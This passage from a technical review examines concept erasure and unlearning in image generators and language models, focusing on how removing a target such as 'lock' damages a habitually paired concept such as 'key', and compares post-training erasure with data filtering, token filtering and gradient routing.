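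Unlike the tests of ReCARE, this study tested on five entries held back from each list. For objects, recognition of the target fell from 83.3% to 1.3%, and of the unseen synonyms from 91.6% to 26.3%. Recognition of the unseen concepts to keep barely changed, from 80.6% to 79.6%. With ESD alone, recognition was 39.9% for the unseen synonyms and 69.9% for the concepts to keep. The retained concepts were again mostly of the same kind as the target, such as the mule and the zebra for "horse", but the result is still good evidence that protection can spread to unlisted concepts, at least among similar things.

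The paper reports one failure, which involves a pair linked in a different way. Erasing the Joker also destroyed Batman. The list of descriptions to erase included "Gotham City antagonist", and the model associates Gotham City so strongly with Batman that steering it away from the phrase also steered it away from him. The paper attributes the failure to the model's bias, but including that phrase in the list also contributed.

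Other lists carry the same risk. The descriptions of Tom Cruise include "Nicole Kidman's Former Spouse", and those of Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, describe her as an ally of Peeta Mellark. The obvious description of a lock is "the thing a key opens". People often describe a thing by what it is paired with, so a habitual partner is especially likely to appear in the text engineers are erasing.

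Erasing only plain synonyms along with the target seems safer. When Amara and colleagues removed a target together with its paraphrases, the average distortion score for look-alikes was 78.3 (higher means less distortion), compared with 71.9 when they removed the target alone. When they added unrelated concepts instead of paraphrases, the score was 71.4.

### The price of protection in a language model

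For language models, the gradient arithmetic gives the cost of protecting a partner perfectly, at least for one small step. A step along the target's gradient $g_B$ harms the partner to the extent that it overlaps with the partner's gradient $g_A$. Engineers can subtract the overlap and move along

$$g_B - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|^2}\,g_A .$$

The partner's loss then stays the same to a first approximation, while the target's loss rises by $\eta\,\|g_B\|^2\,(1-\cos^2)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 1) for locks and (1, 2) for keys, the squared cosine is 0.5 and the corrected step is along (2, −1). With a step size of 0.01, this step raises the loss on locks by 0.05 instead of 0.10 and leaves the loss on keys unchanged.

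Protecting the partner has made each step half as effective, so the engineers need about twice as many. Each extra step may disturb concepts that nobody listed for protection. If the two gradients point the same way, the corrected step is zero, and the engineers can't remove the target without harming the partner.

Peleg and colleagues' results for the Challenger disaster only partly fit this pattern. When they used gradient difference, adding related questions to the retain set protected related knowledge without weakening the removal, but they had also made the forget set more varied.

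The choice of facts about the partner for the retain set also matters. Dahal and colleagues' rule for choosing neighbours excludes facts that help a model infer the deleted one, and it would also be sensible for choosing the retain set for keys. Training on "many old keys are made of brass" protects the concept of a key without revealing anything about locks, whereas training on "a key opens a lock" teaches the model part of what the engineers are trying to remove.

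### Erasing the combination and keeping both members

Sometimes both concepts are harmless and only their combination should be removed, as in a picture of a child with an alcoholic drink. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) address this opposite task in *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. Their method, COGFD, uses a language model to build a graph of combinations that express the same theme, then trains the generator to decouple the features that occur together in them. They report that it removes the combinations while harming the individual concepts less than earlier erasure methods do.

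That this can work at all says something about how a generator handles two concepts at once. Suppose the text vector for a joint prompt were exactly the sum of the vectors for its parts, $c_A + c_B$, and the generator were a single matrix $W$. Then

$$W(c_A + c_B) = Wc_A + Wc_B,$$

and any edit that left both parts alone would leave the combination alone too. Successful removal therefore has to use something that the sum leaves out. That could be the small part of the text vector that depends on the combination, or the nonlinear layers of the generator, which can respond to two concepts together in a way that they do not respond to either alone.

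COGFD's success with children and alcohol shows that an explicit combination can be separable from its two concepts, but a habitual pair such as a lock and a key is a harder case. Children and alcohol seldom appear together in pictures, so a model has little reason to have merged them. With a habitual pair, the prompt "a key" may also produce a lock that nobody asked for. An edit that keeps the model's response to "a key" exactly as it was will keep that lock too, so removing the habit means changing how the model responds to the partner's own name.

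### Whether protection removes the trade-off or moves it

The comparison between ReCARE and STEREO comes closest to showing whether protecting the partner weakens removal, because both methods use the same search for word vectors that bring the target back. STEREO then erases what it has found, while ReCARE also protects a list of partners. When the target was nudity, the score for "person" was 0.94 with ReCARE and 0.11 with STEREO, and nudity was also harder to recover, with a rate of 11.1% instead of 19.6%. When the target was tench, ReCARE raised the score for fresh water from 0.62 to 0.97 and lowered recovery from 3.6% to 0.4%. Only Van Gogh showed a slight trade-off, since recovery rose from 4.0% to 6.0% while the score for stars improved from 0.31 to 0.90. Most of the harm that STEREO did to these partners was therefore unnecessary for thorough removal.

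A trade-off does appear when protection becomes too strong. Kim and colleagues varied the weight λ of the retain loss while removing nudity:

| Weight of retain loss λ | Nudity after textual inversion (%) | "Person" (CARE score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 11.1 | 0.94 |
| 1.25 | 15.9 | 0.92 |
| 1.50 | 30.9 | 0.82 |

Raising the protection weight above 1 clearly weakens removal without helping the partner, whose score is lowest at the heaviest weight. Kim and colleagues say larger weights improve preservation, but their own CARE scores contradict this. The chosen weight of 1 also gives the best score for "person", so chance may have raised the 0.94 a little.

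The results for CRCE are just as irregular. With five synonyms in each training step, recognition of unseen synonyms was 38% with one retained concept, 26% with three, 55% with five and 31% with ten. The paper attributes the bad results to conflicting signals from long lists, but one synonym with one retained concept did as badly as ten synonyms with ten retained concepts. Neither study supports a rule that each additional retained concept weakens removal.

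In other cases, the damage occurs elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues used their anchors to remove sexual content with MACE, a detector found 33 exposed body parts instead of 80, but FID on everyday scenes worsened from 9.2 to 14.3. For celebrities, they had to omit the sibling retain sets because one person's sibling was often also on the removal list. With only the anchors changed, MACE removed slightly more of the targets (recognition fell from 2.5% to 1.6%) and kept slightly less of the others (76.9%, down from 79.0%). The kept-subspace operator has a similar limit by design, because fully protecting the partner preserves whatever the target shares with it.

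So protection prevents much of the damage but shifts some of the rest onto general image quality or unlisted concepts. How much it shifts onto unlisted partners is the least certain part, but this would be quick to measure, since ReCARE trains in about half an hour on a single high-end graphics processor. Engineers could erase "lock" twice, once with "key" on the list of words to keep and once without it, changing nothing else. If the model could still draw keys both times, the other listed words would have protected "key" too. If it could draw them only when "key" was listed, every partner the engineers failed to think of would be at risk.

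## Separating the two concepts during training

Under the strict definition of unlearning, some loss on the partner can be correct, because the retrained reference model learns from less text about the partner. In the earlier example of 1,000 text windows, dropping every window with "lock" also removes 20 of the 50 windows with "key", or 40%. If "key" is the target instead, "lock" loses 20 of its 40 windows, or half.

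Those 20 windows are also more likely than the other 30 to describe a key opening a door. Many of the others may be about piano keys, map keys or key witnesses, so the retrained model might learn a different concept of a key as well as a weaker one.

The engineers could instead delete only the word "lock" and keep the rest of each window. The model would then see all 50 windows with "key", but it would also see many clues to the target concept. From enough sentences like "she turned the key in the … and pushed the door open", it could learn that doors contain something a key turns, and the model would be missing only the name for it.

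### More than one retrained model

"A model trained without locks" can therefore mean one that has read less about keys or one that still knows a good deal about locks. The phrase also doesn't specify whether engineers trained on less text, replaced the removed text with text on any subject, or replaced it with new passages about keys. Each choice produces a model with a different knowledge of keys.

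This makes it hard to say how much damage a removal method has done. Let $P_0$ be the original model's score on the partner, $P_r$ the retrained model's and $P_u$ the unlearned model's. Then

$$P_0 - P_u = (P_0 - P_r) + (P_r - P_u).$$

Part of the loss comes from missing data, and the removal method adds the rest. When MACE erased "lock", recognition of "key" fell from 98% to 50%. If a generator retrained on data without locks scored 90% on "key", the missing data would explain 8 points of the loss and MACE the other 40. If it scored 60%, the missing data would explain 38 points and MACE 10. Nobody seems to have trained such a generator, so the split is unknown.

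A retrained model may also perform better on the target concept than expected. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories, filtering out some of the 48 topics. One model was trained without any stories from the deadlines category, yet it predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. Most of that ability probably comes from general English, which any story teaches, and in their larger experiments the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened with model size. Still, a model that retains some ability with the target after unlearning may be no better at it than a model that was never trained on it.

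### Filtering out a subject and testing its neighbours

Experiments on filtering training data provide examples of such reference models. These experiments remove a whole field of knowledge, and the closest equivalent to the paired concept is a related field.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the text, and tested them on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They express each loss as a compute penalty, where 7% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same score with 7% less computing.

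Removing only the biology articles, which serves as the reference, gave a penalty of 95% on biology and 7% on the neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to give a larger penalty on the neighbouring subjects, because this one missed some biology. A stricter filter that also removed the articles on those subjects raised the penalty on biology only to 96%, but raised the penalty on the neighbouring subjects to 67%. General knowledge improved under both filters because the models used the freed computing to train on other articles.

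In larger models, careful filtering does little harm to neighbouring subjects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Overly aggressive filters did most of their damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. The threshold the researchers chose did not significantly harm either subject, but it also reduced hazardous knowledge only modestly. Accuracy on questions about that knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its lead over chance.

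In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. Accuracy on one test of hazardous biology fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, roughly chance, while the MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. In another version, they used a classifier to re-examine the flagged documents in the final phase of training and replaced those it rejected with harmless ones, so the models saw about as much science as before. MMLU stayed at 44.8%, and the hazardous biology score was only slightly higher, at 26.8%.

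Engineers could use the same remedy for a pair, replacing the 20 windows that contain both words with 20 new ones about door keys that never mention a lock. Without these additions, the model's knowledge of keys could be damaged more than its knowledge of biology was in these experiments, because biology has a large literature of its own, while "key" loses 40% of its text.

### Removing words instead of documents

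Filtering out only the words tied to the unwanted concept protects related concepts better than deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data and tried to keep biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then treated those tokens in one of two ways. *Loss masking* leaves the tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

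For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than models trained with document filtering. The strongest result came from removing tokens in training a model with 1.8 billion parameters, which then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with token removal scored slightly lower on biology questions, but no lower on other sciences.

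The models do seem to learn some medicine from medical words that they see but aren't trained to predict. An attacker needed roughly four times as much text to restore the models' medical ability by further training after removal as after loss masking. The two methods differ only in whether the model could see the medical words while predicting the others.

For a habitual pair, the difficulty is deciding which tokens to mark. Rathi and Radford wanted their classifier to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just "catheter". A classifier for locks that worked this way might mark "turn the key in the lock" and so remove "key" from the sentences that best explain it. Filtering also leaves a subject recognisable, since a simple probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an ordinary one.

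### Confining the target to chosen parameters

Filtering discards what the model could have learned about keys from text about locks. Another approach trains on all the text but steers what the model learns about the target into parameters that engineers can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. In the version for language models, engineers add extra neurons to some layers before training. On chosen tokens in text about the target, they reduce or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the model learns about the target mostly in the new neurons. After training, they delete the new neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair it.

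*Selective gradient masking*, which Shilov and colleagues developed from this, reserves a small part of the existing network, such as one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. For a training text $x$, each parameter $\theta_j$ follows the rule

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell$ the loss. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 0 if $x$ is about the target and $\theta_j$ lies outside the reserved part, and 1 otherwise. For text that is definitely not about the target, the method also sets the reserved part to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it. Text of uncertain status trains everything in the usual way. After training, engineers set the reserved part to zero for good.

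These three kinds of text suggest a way to treat a habitual pair:

| Windows | Treatment | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with "lock" only | target | reserved part |
| 30 with "key" only | not the target | everything else |
| 20 with both | uncertain | all |

The 20 shared windows could then still improve the model's general knowledge of keys, which they couldn't do if they were filtered out. Nobody appears to have tried this with paired concepts.

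Some evidence suggests that training can separate things a network would otherwise represent together. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and restore them. An ordinary network trained on only half of the digits could restore the other half well, so the two groups share most of their features. When the network was trained with gradient routing and a penalty on large activations, it stored 0–4 in the first 16 numbers and 5–9 in the last 16. A decoder given only the last 16 produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

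Results on neighbouring subjects are less encouraging. In the Wikipedia experiment, selective gradient masking had a compute penalty of 99% on biology, 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 5% on general knowledge. Filtering out only biology had a penalty of 7% on the neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues still prefer masking, because it left the model worse at biology at any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects. But they compared it with filtered models from earlier in training. Someone who mainly wanted to protect the neighbouring subjects would do better to use the simple filter and finish training, which removes nearly as much biology.

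### Missing labels and absorption

These methods are most useful when engineers fail to find all the text about the target. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English documents, so a little missed text can be enough to teach a model the target. Once the reserved part of the network specialises in the target, it tends to handle unlabelled text about the target as well, so the rest of the network learns less from that text. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*.

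Shilov and colleagues tested how much of a concept survives deletion when some of its training text is unlabelled. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then removed Spanish. The model still knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. The fraction was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Two languages are also far easier to separate than the concepts of a lock and a key, because most Spanish words never occur in English.

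Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage with more realistic subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each subject, which engineers can switch off. They labelled only half the training data for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. With the relevant module off, the model was as capable in the removed subject as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

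However, absorption could harm the partner concept, because it extends beyond the target. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's activations, the output vectors for "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ended up among those most closely aligned with that dimension. Parameters reserved for locks might likewise absorb some of the model's knowledge of keys, which would be lost when those parameters were deleted. Absorption may also explain why selective gradient masking damaged knowledge of subjects close to biology more than the simple filter did. Training the model on text about keys with the reserved parameters switched off should help, but only if engineers label enough of that text.

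GRAM lets developers adjust this trade-off by setting the probability that text about the target also updates the shared parameters. A higher probability lets the rest of the network learn more from that text, including about the partner, but separates the target less cleanly. Roland and colleagues warn that abilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate by any method.

### When one concept rarely appears alone

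If keys appeared without locks in only a few passages, would those be enough for a model to learn the two concepts separately? In a simple linear model, they would, but at a price. Suppose a model predicts something from two signals, one for "lock" and one for "key", whose correlation is $r$. To estimate the key's own effect with a given precision, it needs

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times as much data as it would if the signals were independent. In the 1,000 windows, $r$ is 0.42 and the factor is only 1.2. If each word instead appeared in 50 windows and 49 of them contained both, $r$ would be 0.98 and the factor 24.

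Training by small steps delays the separation of the two concepts. When the two signals are equally common, the model learns what depends on their sum faster than what depends on their difference, by a factor of $(1+r)/(1-r)$. When $r$ is 0.98, this factor is 99. Early in training, the model therefore treats a lock and a key as nearly one thing, and it learns to tell them apart later. A large training set may still contain enough exceptions for it to do so. If one window in 1,000 has a key without a lock, a billion windows include a million such exceptions.

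No controlled study seems to have tested this on paired concepts in a language model or an image generator, so it is unclear how well the arithmetic carries over. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attributes combine by simple vector addition in word embeddings, which is why word analogies work. That result assumes the attributes are weakly correlated, whereas habitually paired concepts are strongly correlated. Their experiment with the months suggests that deleting windows where two concepts appear together cannot replace adding windows where each appears alone, because other words still link them.

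### Cost compared with removal after training

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering added less than 1% to the computing for a training run, but engineers have to repeat the whole run for every new combination of targets. GRAM produces all the combinations from one run. In a test with four removable subjects, it needed a fifth of the computing that five separately filtered models would have taken. But engineers must choose the targets before training starts. If someone asks for the removal of "lock" from a finished image generator, engineers have to retrain it or edit it with a method such as ReCARE, which takes about half an hour.

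The extra effort of separating the concepts during training mostly makes the removal harder to undo. In the Wikipedia experiment, the language-model method RMU removed biology after training, and the model recovered it after 50 steps of further training on text that included biology. Recovery took 350 steps for the model trained with selective gradient masking and 325 for the one trained with only the biology articles filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. Unlike filtering, though, circuit breaking stopped a model from using hazardous information in its prompt.

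The evidence that training-time methods are more selective is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking had similarly small effects on general ability, but such broad tests can miss severe damage to the paired concept. A fair comparison would remove the same target concept both ways and then test the concept usually paired with it. It would also include a retrained model to show how much of the loss comes from the missing text alone.
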